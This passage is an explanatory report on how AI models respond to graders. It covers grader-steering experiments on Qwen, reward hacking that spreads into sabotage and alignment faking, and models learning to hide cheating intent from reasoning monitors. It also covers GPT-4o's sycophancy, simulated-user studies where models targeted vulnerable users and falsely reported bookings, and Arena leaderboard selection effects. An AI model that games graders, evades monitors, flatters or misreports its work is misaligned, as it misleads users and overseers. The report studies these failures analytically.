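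The result is reassuring, but the vectors may have captured only part of what the model represents about graders. Anthropic also found that making training environments look more like real use considerably changed some of the same coding habits but only modestly reduced grader awareness. Something other than grader awareness must therefore contribute to those habits.

### Steering towards an automated grader

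*Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment* (2026) describes a similar experiment on Qwen3.6-27B, an open model. The researchers wrote 270 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a script would check the answer or a person would evaluate it, and used the difference in the model's activity between the two versions as v. Steering towards the script made the model more willing to cause a death in a fictional company and to kill or do physical harm in text adventures. It also gave more answers that it knew to be false, sometimes reasoning that a trivia test might count a common misconception as correct. Steering towards a human evaluator mostly had the opposite effect.

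Several of the paper's results don't fit its title. In the text adventures, steering towards the script made the model less likely to deceive or manipulate. Steering towards a human evaluator made it more sycophantic and made it cheat more on a set of coding tasks that can't be solved honestly. Refusals of harmful requests showed no clear change.

The original prompts also vary both the grader and the criterion, since a script checks whether an answer is correct and a person judges its overall quality. A reader separated the two in a follow-up posted with the study. In the table, the first number is the result of steering slightly towards a human or a quality judgment, and the second is the result of steering slightly towards a machine or a correctness check. The last column gives the gap between an answer's score under a flawed grading instruction and its actual quality, so a larger gap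 means more gaming of the grader.

| Direction | Causes the death (%) | Leaks company secrets (%) | Gap between score and quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54 → 88 | 72 → 88 | 13 → 23 |
| Machine or human only | 72 → 72 | 72 → 72 | 12 → 23 |
| Correctness or quality only | 56 → 78 | 50 → 92 | 18 → 15 |
| Random | 66 → 72 | 78 → 62 | 18 → 17 |

The increase in gaming seems to come from the idea of a machine grader, and the harmful actions from the idea that only correctness counts. The random direction changed the rate of leaks by 16 points, as much as the original direction did, so the original leak result could just be an effect of disturbing the model. The result for the death scenario differed more clearly from the random one. But at three times the strength, even the random direction changed the rates for both scenarios by tens of points.

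The researchers think that training has given the model a different character for automatically graded tasks, because it is hard to see why a script would reward killing someone. Another possibility is that the model takes a task graded by a script to be a game with no real stakes. They doubt that Qwen reasons much about its grader, and their best guess is that training left it with a collection of bad habits that certain contexts trigger. The evidence all comes from one fairly small model.

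### When cheating spreads

Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking* (2025) gives the clearest case of cheating on grades leading to other kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on coding environments from Anthropic's own training that they knew allowed cheating. The model learned to cheat. It also cooperated with malicious people, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share its developers' aims, though nobody had rewarded it for any of this. When asked to work on code for detecting this sort of cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

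Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made the model behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. A developer who tested it only in conversation would have missed the problem.

One remedy, which the researchers call inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. The model still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. Their explanation is that a model learns to defy its developers more generally when it cheats against their wishes, but not when it cheats with permission. Preventing the cheating also reduced the other misbehaviour, as did safety training on a wider range of situations. Inoculation is useful mainly when a developer can't find every flaw in its graders. The cheating is still a problem because the work it produces is bad.

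Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), who studied the same o3 training run as *Measuring reward seeking*, ran some of Anthropic's tests and found no spread of this kind. The two results don't necessarily conflict. Anthropic had chosen environments where cheating was easy, whereas successful cheating remained very rare in the o3 run, so the model had little to generalise from.

### Whether such reasoning is harmful

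Schoen and Nitishinskaya use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight that isn't part of the task. They don't consider it harmful in itself, and they expect capable models to develop it because it is useful for many purposes. They study it because a model would need it to get around monitoring, and because it makes test results harder to interpret. In one of their examples, a model decides not to cheat because something may be monitoring its actions. That reason would no longer apply if the model thought nobody was watching.

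Critics object to treating such reasoning as a fault. A capable model will naturally consider where its input came from, and a made-up scenario often looks made up. A student who notices that a question is an exam question hasn't done anything wrong. The wording of a model's reasoning is also poor evidence of its motives. "To get a higher reward, I should do X" could be a loose way of talking about doing well, an imitation of texts about AI, a step towards some other goal, or a sign that the model wants reward.

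Some critics also attribute to habit some of the behavior that others attribute to a goal. A model may keep overstating its success after a user has asked it several times to stop, which looks more like a habit rewarded in training than an attempt to win that user's approval. The OpenAI measurements are the best evidence against explaining everything this way, since a fixed habit wouldn't reverse when the model's beliefs about its grader did. Both explanations can be true of the same model, and nobody has measured how much each contributes in ordinary use.

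The most important safety question is how a model behaves when it thinks that no grader will see its work or that the grader wants something bad. The o3 checkpoints broke their promises when they believed they would be rewarded for it, while Claude's behaviour barely got worse when Anthropic suppressed its grader awareness. These results aren't directly comparable because the models and interventions were different. Changing what a model thinks its grader likes is also a harsher test than making it think less about being graded.

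### Whether graders should see the reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a developer must decide whether to let the training grader read it. When a model plans to cheat, the plan often appears in its reasoning but may not be visible in the finished work. A grader that reads both can therefore penalise cheating that it would otherwise reward.

A model can avoid a penalty for cheating either by not cheating or by not writing about it, and a grader that relies on the model's reasoning rewards both equally. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tested this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. Reading the model's reasoning was a much better way to detect cheating than looking only at its actions. When they also penalised the model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, it eventually learned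 to keep cheating without stating the intention. They recommend against putting strong training pressure directly on the reasoning of the most capable models.

Developers who follow this advice treat the reasoning much like the verdicts of a reference panel, as something to check and never to train on. The price is that some cheating will earn full reward, because the grader sees only the result. The developer can still have a separate monitor read the reasoning, then repair the grader or the task when the monitor finds cheating. (Claude's Outcomes feature also keeps an agent's reasoning from its grader, but there the purpose is to stop the reasoning from influencing the verdict.)

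A model's written reasoning is an incomplete record of its thinking about the grader, even when that reasoning is not penalised. In one set of tests on two o3 checkpoints, the model mentioned the grader in 30% to 32% of its transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. Anthropic likewise found that in some of its coding environments, Claude was often aware of the grader without saying so.

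## User ratings and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Sycophancy is the tendency of a language model to tell people what they want to hear, for example by praising weak work or giving up a correct answer when someone objects. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. Users posted examples of it praising absurd business plans and congratulating someone who had stopped taking psychiatric medication. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published two accounts of what had happened. Among other changes, the update had added a reward based on users' ratings, which made users graders of the model.

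### What changed

OpenAI trains GPT-4o on several reward signals at once. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), these cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including fresher data, better use of the model's memory of earlier conversations, and an additional reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

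The two accounts describe the thumbs data a little differently. The earlier one, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, presents it as an established part of training and blames the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. The later one calls it an addition. Both could be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings differently. Neither account explains how OpenAI converted a thumbs rating into a reward. Each rating applies to a single answer, so it doesn't provide the pair of answers that the Bradley–Terry formula requires.

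### Why OpenAI released it

Before the launch, the results of OpenAI's offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts on subjects such as maths, coding and personality, generally looked good. The small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers, employees who spend time talking to each new model, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. None of the tests that OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk for some time.

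The user trial was weaker evidence than it looked because it relied partly on the same kind of feedback the model had just trained on. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If users tend to reward flattery, a more flattering model will do well in both training and the trial. The expert testers, whose job was to check the result, were the closest thing to a reference panel. OpenAI released the model anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

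OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, it could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### What OpenAI established and what it suspected

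OpenAI's explanation of why ChatGPT became more sycophantic is more tentative than the common story that thumbs-up data caused it. OpenAI knows what it changed, what its tests indicated and that the released model was more sycophantic, but it calls its account of the causes an "early assessment". Each change may have contributed, and OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and so probably amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

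To find the cause, OpenAI could have retrained the model several times, leaving out one change each time. Neither account reports such an experiment or gives the weights of the signals. The thumbs data is a plausible cause, but nothing published shows that the update would have been fine without it.

### How mixing signals moves the target

Suppose a developer combines its main reward with a user reward that has weight w:

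total reward = (1 − w) · main reward + w · user reward

In this invented example, an accurate answer scores 0.80 on the main reward and 0.60 with users, while a flattering answer scores 0.70 and 0.75. The last column below uses the exact solution given earlier, with β = 0.1 and a starting model that gives the two answers equally often.

| Weight of user reward (w) | Accurate answer | Flattering answer | Flattering share after training |
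|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 27% |
| 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 38% |
| 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 62% |

The flattering answer scores higher once w, the weight on user ratings, exceeds 0.4. This crossover point is the accurate answer's lead on the main reward divided by the sum of that lead and the flattering answer's lead with users: 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.15) = 0.4. If users' scores were twice as far apart, the crossover would fall to 0.25, so a developer can't judge a signal's influence from its weight alone. Even below the crossover, any weight above zero makes flattery more common.

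By the same arithmetic, two changes that look harmless separately can together make the flattering answer score higher. With w = 0.3, the accurate answer still leads by 0.025. Suppose another change, such as new training data, halves its lead on the main reward from 0.10 to 0.05. Without the user signal, the accurate answer would still lead by 0.05. With both changes, its lead is 0.7 × 0.05 − 0.3 × 0.15, or −0.01, so the flattering answer scores higher. Something like this may have happened to GPT-4o, but OpenAI hasn't published the figures needed to check.

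### Meta's experiment with heart reactions

Meta has published an experiment of this kind in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether an answer from Meta's chatbot would get a heart, a reaction that people can attach to its messages. They then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters, varying the weight for hearts while keeping the weights for helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

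| Weight of hearts | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users attach hearts to only about one message in a thousand, often to end a conversation warmly. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart. The model most heavily optimised for hearts sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to people who hadn't finished. Both models trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

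The extra goodbyes can't explain much of the gain, however. Even if "bye" doubled the chance of a heart wherever it appeared, they would raise the heart rate by only about 2%. The more visible change was a bubbly tone, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The 28% gain is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the smaller gain is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 19%.

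Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when an answer also scores highly on helpfulness. In the invented example above, a minimum main reward of 0.75 would rule out the flattering answer however users rated it, and user ratings would affect only the choice between answers that met the minimum. This works only if flattery doesn't also raise the main reward.

### What users know and what they miss

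The case for user feedback is that users know what they wanted. InstructGPT's raters had to guess what a customer meant and couldn't see where the answer would be used. A user who asked for help with a spreadsheet knows whether the formula worked. Han and colleagues argue that professional raters follow guidelines that may not reflect what ordinary users care about. User ratings also cost almost nothing to collect. OpenAI still considers them useful and says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

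But a user is also part of the conversation being graded. Their messages can reveal their opinions, hopes and mood before the model answers, whereas the model normally has no information about a hired rater. If someone asks whether they were right to cut off a friend, the answer partly judges them, which may affect how they rate it. Users often can't check an answer, since they tend to ask about things they don't know. They also tend to rate it immediately. Someone who asks whether to leave a job can click thumbs-up within a minute but may need a year to find out whether the advice was good.

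Meta's heart-based reward model sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals, because people seldom react warmly when a chatbot turns them down. Filtering the training data for such cases barely helped, so Meta relied on its separate safety reward.

### Earlier warnings

Researchers had evidence of these problems before the update. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analysed 15,000 human comparisons of answers from Anthropic's models. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, and a statistical model estimated how each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. Being more truthful also made an answer more likely to be preferred, but no single feature changed that probability by more than about 6 percentage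 points.

The team also tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. Corrections that included an explanation usually scored above the agreeable answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeable answer still scored higher 45% of the time. The test was demanding because the researchers had chosen each agreeable answer from 4,096 attempts to be as convincing as possible.

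More optimisation didn't always increase sycophancy. Using that reward model to choose the best of up to 32 answers reduced two kinds of sycophancy, while reinforcement learning increased some kinds. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so preference data can't fully explain the behaviour.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied training a model directly on user feedback, with a language model playing the users. In one setting, simulated users told a therapy chatbot about an urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. Most disliked being encouraged, but a vulnerable minority rewarded it. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model encouraged them and behaved properly with almost everyone else.

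The reward favors a model that can tell users apart. Suppose 98% of users approve of sensible advice and the other 2% approve only of encouragement. A model that gives everyone sensible advice earns 98% approval, but one that gives each group what it prefers can earn 100%. An average over all users would hardly reveal the difference. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity didn't reveal it either, since the model trained with 2% of such users scored no differently from the original.

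In another setting, where a booking failed and the user couldn't see the error, the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through. When Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the model stopped lying but began talking users out of booking.

The models in both studies are now old, and Williams and colleagues tested only simulated users. Those users' backgrounds contained hints about who was gullible, although the targeting didn't depend on the exact wording. Real conversations may give weaker clues, but a chatbot with memory can collect them over many conversations.

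### After the rollback

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to expert testers, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even small updates. Some of the effort to reduce sycophancy extended to training. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) notes that GPT-5's system card, OpenAI's safety report on the model, describes a reward signal aimed specifically at sycophancy.

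Developers have since reported improvements, based on measurements of their own models. Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 70% to 85% lower than its predecessor on sycophancy and on encouraging users' delusions, and Google said that Gemini 3 was less sycophantic than earlier versions.

Independent results have been less encouraging, though they cover older models. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. When a Reddit community had judged the writer of a post to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the writer's actions 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48% higher, apparently meaning 48 percentage points.

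The results also depend on what counts as sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses separate tests for abandoning a correct answer, echoing a user's opinion and protecting a user's self-image. A model could improve on one test without improving on the others. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues object in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) that research on sycophancy generally doesn't test how people perceive the answers.

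Cheng and colleagues tested this in experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or a more critical one. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about 25% more in the right, were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship, and trusted the chatbot more. In an earlier version of the study, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that participants rated the quality of its answers 9% higher. Yet according to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), participants considered both kinds of chatbot equally objective, which suggests they couldn't tell when one was too agreeable.

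In its first account of the update, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction instead of their immediate reactions. This should help when bad advice has consequences that the user notices and blames on the chatbot. But Fortune (2026) reports that after a brief experiment, 13% more participants said they were likely to use the sycophantic chatbot again than said so of the other chatbot. They might have changed their minds later. If they did return, a developer that measured satisfaction by repeat visits would count the flattery as a success.

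## Public votes and the Arena leaderboard

Arena is a website that ranks AI models by public vote. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started it in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, and it later became a company, at first called LMArena. Voters ask their own questions and compare two answers side by side without knowing which models wrote them.

### From votes to a ranking

A visitor types a request, and two anonymous models answer it. The visitor votes for one answer or declares a tie, and Arena then reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the names appear count towards the ranking. Arena fits the Bradley–Terry formula to these votes, so beating a strong model raises a score more than beating a weak one, and the ranking can compare models that have never been paired. The scores use the same scale as chess ratings. A lead of 400 points means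 10-to-1 odds of winning, a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time, and a lead of 15 points means winning about 52%.

Developers had good reasons to take the ranking seriously. Most older benchmarks had fixed questions, often multiple-choice, that a model could have seen in training. Arena's voters ask new questions every day about things they want to know, and company names are hidden so that voters can't favour one. The Next Web (2026) reports that developers consult the rankings before releases and product decisions, but adds that the votes measure which answer people prefer, not whether it is correct.

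Companies competed hard for first place. In November 2024, an experimental version of Google's Gemini took the lead on the 14th, OpenAI's GPT-4o replaced it on the 20th, and another version of Gemini took first place on the 21st. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argues that one company could hardly take the lead twice in a week unless it was testing several versions at once.

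### Two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open model, in early April 2025, and it immediately ranked second on the Arena leaderboard. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, users were confused because it didn't seem as good as some models ranked below it. The version on the leaderboard was different from the one Meta had released and was "optimized for conversationality". Meta's launch announcement had called it an experimental chat version, but that was easy to miss.

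Surge AI, one of the companies that supply graders, gives an example in which the experimental version of Meta's model was asked what time it was and responded with bulleted options, bold text and emojis, without answering the question. The version that Meta had released ranked 32nd when Arena added it.

Meta said that it experiments with many custom variants and that this one was tuned for chat and also did well on Arena. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, Arena said that Meta's interpretation of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model for human preference. Arena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and promised to change its policies.

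The votes were real, and people preferred the experimental version's answers, but its grade appeared beside the name of a model that wrote differently. Meta never released the experimental version, so outsiders couldn't test how much of the 30-place gap came from style alone.

### Testing many variants and publishing one

Later that month, Singh and colleagues published their study, which covered 2 million comparisons and 243 models from 42 developers. They found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the main leaderboard before releasing Llama 4, and another 16 on the leaderboard for images. Google had tested 10 on the main leaderboard between January and March 2025. The researchers found no private tests by academic laboratories. A developer could see all its private scores and publish only the score of the variant it chose to release.

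This raises the published score even if the variants are equally good. Every score contains some random error, and the developer picks the variant with the luckiest one. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve and typically measure 10 points (one standard deviation). The expected error of the highest score is then:

| Variants tested | Expected excess of the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
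| 2 | 6 points |
| 5 | 12 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
| 27 | 20 points |
| 50 | 22 points |

A developer could publish a score that is 15 points too high by choosing the version that did best in testing. This is normal practice and can be done in good faith, without training on any votes.

An error of 10 points is realistic for a new model. If the model faces equally strong opponents whose scores are already known, and nobody votes for a tie, the error after n votes is about 347/√n points, or 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6 after 3,000.

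Singh and colleagues tested the effect by entering the same small model, Aya-Vision-8B, under two names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the two scores had overlapping confidence intervals, so the gap was within the expected noise. This is correct, since chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide about a quarter of the time. But it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who picks the higher score benefits from that noise.

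LMArena's objection to the size of the effect was better supported. The paper reports in one place that testing ten variants adds about 100 points, and in another that testing 20 adds about 50. Both numbers come from a simulation, and LMArena pointed out that they depend on the assumed spread of the variants' scores. By the arithmetic used in the table, testing ten variants adds 100 points only if their scores have a standard deviation of about 65. LMArena estimated a gain of around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and the formula above gives about 14.

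LMArena also said that the excess shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive. If the winning variant's score is 15 points too high after 1,000 votes, another 2,000 votes would reduce the excess to about 5 points. The problem is therefore worst around the launch, when a high rank gets the most publicity.

Fresh votes remove only part of the gain from selection, because some variants really do appeal to voters more than others. Suppose true appeal and random error each have a standard deviation of 10 points. The top scorer of ten variants will appear about 22 points above average, and fresh votes will remove only half of that. LMArena says any lasting gain must come from "substantial model improvements", and that such selection is a good thing. This is true if voters' preferences match quality. But if the winning variant appeals to them because it uses more emojis, the developer has selected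 for bias, and the variant will keep its lead as more votes come in.

The two sides also disagreed about whether private testing was open to everyone. LMArena said that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could enter as many variants as capacity allowed. It added that Cohere, where many of the researchers worked, had tested nine in 2025. Singh and colleagues had already reported some of Cohere's tests, which were part of their experiment, and said that Cohere had never tested a private variant before. They first learned that others were testing several at once when they complained to the organisers in November 2024. In its reply, LMArena promised to "explicitly state" in a future policy that everyone could test multiple variants, which suggests that the existing policy hadn't made this clear. If only some developers know that they can do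 this, they have an advantage even if the rules allow everyone to do it.

### When a developer's own tests choose the release

The same problem affects safety tests that a developer runs on its own models. If the developer tests one version after another and releases the first that passes, every released model will have passed, whether or not the developer's methods are sound.

For example, suppose a developer's training method always produces a serious flaw, and its tests catch the flaw nine times out of ten. Each version then has an independent 10% chance of passing, and if the developer can make 20 versions, the probability that at least one passes is 88%. A sound method whose models always pass would be ten times as likely as the flawed one to pass on the first attempt, but only about 1.1 times as likely to produce a pass within 20 attempts, so someone who sees only the final result learns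 very little about whether the method is sound.

Developers try to fix the problems a test finds, so later versions may really be better. But a fix can also cover only the situations in the test. Testers can make this less likely by searching for new failures in each version instead of repeating a fixed list, although the developer still stops when the testers no longer find anything serious. A separate set of tests, run only on the final version, would be stronger evidence, but less so if that version fails and the developer uses the result to make another. Publishing the number of versions tested, and how each did, would at least let outsiders allow for how the final version was selected.

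### Learning from the voters' questions

Developers also get data from Arena. A company that runs its own model for the site receives every question put to that model. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google's models accounted for 19.2% of the data and OpenAI's for 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, together accounted for 29.7%. Companies that test more variants receive more questions. On its busiest day, a single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of comparisons, compared with 3.3% for a model from Reka, a smaller company.

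LMArena replied that open models accounted for 40.9% of comparisons, not the 8.8% it attributed to the paper. Most of the gap arises because the paper's figure of about 9% covers only fully open-source models. Adding open-weight models brings it to 38.6%. LMArena defended the unequal sampling, saying it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience.

Arena's questions are useful to developers partly because they repeat. Of the questions that Cohere received from Arena in December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January. To see how much a developer could gain, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model with different proportions of Arena data. GPT-4o then compared their answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena's users.

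| Share of training data from Arena | Wins on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The paper describes the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% on Arena-Hard as a relative gain of 112%. LMArena objected that this does not directly measure performance on its leaderboard, because a model judged the answers instead of human voters. The objection is fair, though the researchers had chosen Arena-Hard because its results closely track the leaderboard's.

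Singh and colleagues take the flat scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, as a sign that the model was overfitting to Arena. The evidence for this is weaker, because training on real people's questions could make a model more helpful in conversation without teaching it more facts, and MMLU wouldn't detect that improvement. A better check would be to have people compare the three models on questions from outside Arena.

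The study also found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 models but listed only 47 as retired. This matters because the Bradley–Terry formula assumes that comparisons happen under the same conditions. Suppose a model is weak at coding and is removed while most questions are about writing. Its old results still affect the scores of the models it was compared with, even after coding questions become common. In the researchers' simulation with four models, retiring one halfway through changed the ranking of the other three. LMArena promised to mark retired models clearly.

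### What style control can remove

Arena tries to correct for voters' taste in presentation with a method called style control. It adds a term to the Bradley–Terry formula for measurable features such as length and formatting:

ln(odds that A beats B) = r(A) − r(B) + c · (style of A − style of B)

The number c measures how much a feature, such as answer length, affects votes. Voters compare models A and B many times, and sometimes A's answer is longer and sometimes B's. If the longer answer tends to win in both cases, the fit attributes that advantage to length instead of to either model.

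Suppose model A beats model B in 57% of votes, which would normally put A 49 points ahead. If A's answers are typically one unit longer than B's and c is 0.2, style control reduces the lead to 14 points, so a developer gains less from padding every answer.

Style control corrects only for features that someone has thought to measure. Length is easy to count, but flattery and a confident tone are harder to measure, and voters may reward both. It also can't supply information that voters never had, such as the errors that Hosking and colleagues' raters missed in assertive answers.

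Like any deduction for length, style control can penalise useful content as well as padding. Using a single value of c for all tasks also hides differences between them. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 the company made scores without style control the default for its search leaderboard, because style affected votes differently there than in ordinary chat.

Arena has since used the same approach on other biases. In March 2026, it began turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons. The votes from these chats favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. Arena added a term for each bias before counting the votes. It also filters out people whose voting patterns look arbitrary and comparisons in which a model reveals its identity.

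It is hard to say how often voters still choose the worse answer. Surge AI reviewed 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one case, voters preferred an answer that made up a line from *The Wizard of Oz*. But two people choosing at random between two answers would disagree half the time, so a 52% rate would mean that the votes contain no useful information. That is hard to reconcile with the leaderboard, where newer, more capable models usually rank above older ones. Surge also sells expert grading to the same developers, so it has a reason to make public voting look bad.

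### Payments from the companies it ranks

Arena began selling evaluations in September 2025. In a January 2026 announcement, LMArena (2026) named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies using its evaluations to improve their models, including for "user preferences". It had also raised $150 million at a $1.7 billion valuation, and its sales were running at about $30 million a year. By June, sales had reached $100 million a year, according to Constantin's (2026) *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*. UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation* reports a further investment round in October.

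Arena sells developers information about what its users like and ranks those developers' models by the same preferences. A customer can use this information to rise in the ranking without any favouritism from Arena. According to Sacra, an investment research company, customers pay based on how many comparisons, votes and prompts they use, so Arena earns more when developers test more. Heavy testing of unreleased variants also makes selection effects larger.

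None of this shows that Arena has changed a rank for money. It is also in a better position than the auditors in Gujarat whom factories chose and paid, because the public casts the votes and Arena publishes the code that turns them into scores. However, Arena releases only a fraction of the data, so outsiders can repeat the calculation on that fraction but can't check every vote behind the current ranking.

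Arena now wants to grade more than preferences. Cadena 3's *La plataforma de IA Arena alcanza una valoración de 3.1 mil millones* reports that the company told investors and the press that the world needs a neutral third party to measure how safe AI is in use. In October 2026, Arena launched an Alignment Index, which tracks failures such as unauthorised actions and false claims to have finished a task. Several OpenAI models lead the preliminary ranking, and Claude Opus 5.5 is sixth. That order may be correct, but OpenAI is one of Arena's named customers, so readers have to take Arena's neutrality partly on trust.

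Measures based on behaviour can go wrong too. One of Arena's scores for agents rewarded a model for fixing a mistake after a user corrected it. Because a model could earn this credit only after making a mistake, models that made more mistakes had more chances to earn it. Arena rewrote the score in September 2026 and explained the fault publicly.

### The rules on private testing in 2026

Singh and colleagues recommended five changes. The table compares them with the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, which the company updated on 30 April 2026.

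| Recommendation in 2025 | Arena's rule in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Only the developer sees the scores of unreleased variants |
| Set a public limit, such as three private variants at a time | Developers may test multiple variants, as capacity allows |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | No quota; Arena may retire models that are unavailable, outdated or worse value |
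| Show models more often when their scores are uncertain | Usually equal chances, with more for new or leading models |
| List all retired models | Arena keeps a public list |

Arena rejected the first recommendation in 2025. It argued that publishing scores for unreleased models makes no sense because nobody else can test them, TechCrunch reported. This would be a good reason not to rank them, but Arena could still publish how many variants a developer tested and how widely their scores varied. Readers could then estimate how much luck contributed to the winner's score.

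Other rules have become stricter since Llama 4. A developer that gives the public early access to a model through Arena must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. Arena removes the model from the ranking if the released version differs. The developer can't stop the test of a public model to avoid a bad score, but it can withdraw a privately tested variant at any time.

Since September 2025, Arena has also marked a model's score as preliminary if it tested the model anonymously before release. It removes the label after enough new votes. LMArena originally proposed this only for developers that tested more than ten models in parallel, with a threshold of 2,000 new votes. The current rule applies even to a single private test, but has no stated vote threshold.

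## Claude's Outcomes feature: a grader that checks finished work

Outcomes is a feature of Claude Managed Agents, a service that runs AI agents on Anthropic's servers. The customer describes the work and writes a rubric, an agent does the work, and a separate grader either passes it as finished or sends it back with comments. According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), which announced the public beta in May, agents can correct their work this way "without a human needing to review each attempt". One customer, the writing tool Spiral, returns only the drafts that pass.

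### The rubric and the loop

The documentation, Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, gives the example of a spreadsheet that estimates what the retailer Costco is worth from its expected future cash flows. The sample rubric has 12 criteria, including these:

- The model uses revenue data from the last five fiscal years.
- It states its growth assumptions, and they are reasonable.
- Its long-run growth rate is no higher than that of the whole economy.
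- All the figures are in one spreadsheet file with clearly labelled sheets.

A grader can check the first and last of these by opening the file. The word "reasonable" leaves the decision to the grader, although Anthropic itself advises against vague criteria because they make verdicts noisy. Customers without a rubric can show Claude a good example of the work and have it write the rubric, in which case the same model may write the rubric, do the work and grade it.

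The grader works in its own context window, meaning that it sees the rubric and the finished files but not the agent's reasoning. It judges each criterion separately and explains which ones the work failed. The agent revises the work and a new grader checks all of it again. The customer can set a limit on these rounds, which is three by default and at most twenty. Each evaluation ends with one of five results:

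| Result | What it means |
|---|---|
| satisfied | The work passed, and the agent stops |
| needs_revision | The grader found a problem, and the agent tries again |
| max_iterations_reached | The agent used up its rounds without a pass |
| failed | The rubric doesn't fit the work, for example because it contradicts the description |
| interrupted | The customer stopped the job |

The result "failed" is a bit misleading, because it refers to a faulty rubric rather than bad work. Work that never passes ends with "max_iterations_reached". The agent saves its files before the grader sees them, so a customer's software that doesn't check the result could collect a rejected draft and treat it as finished.

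### A brief that passed on the third attempt

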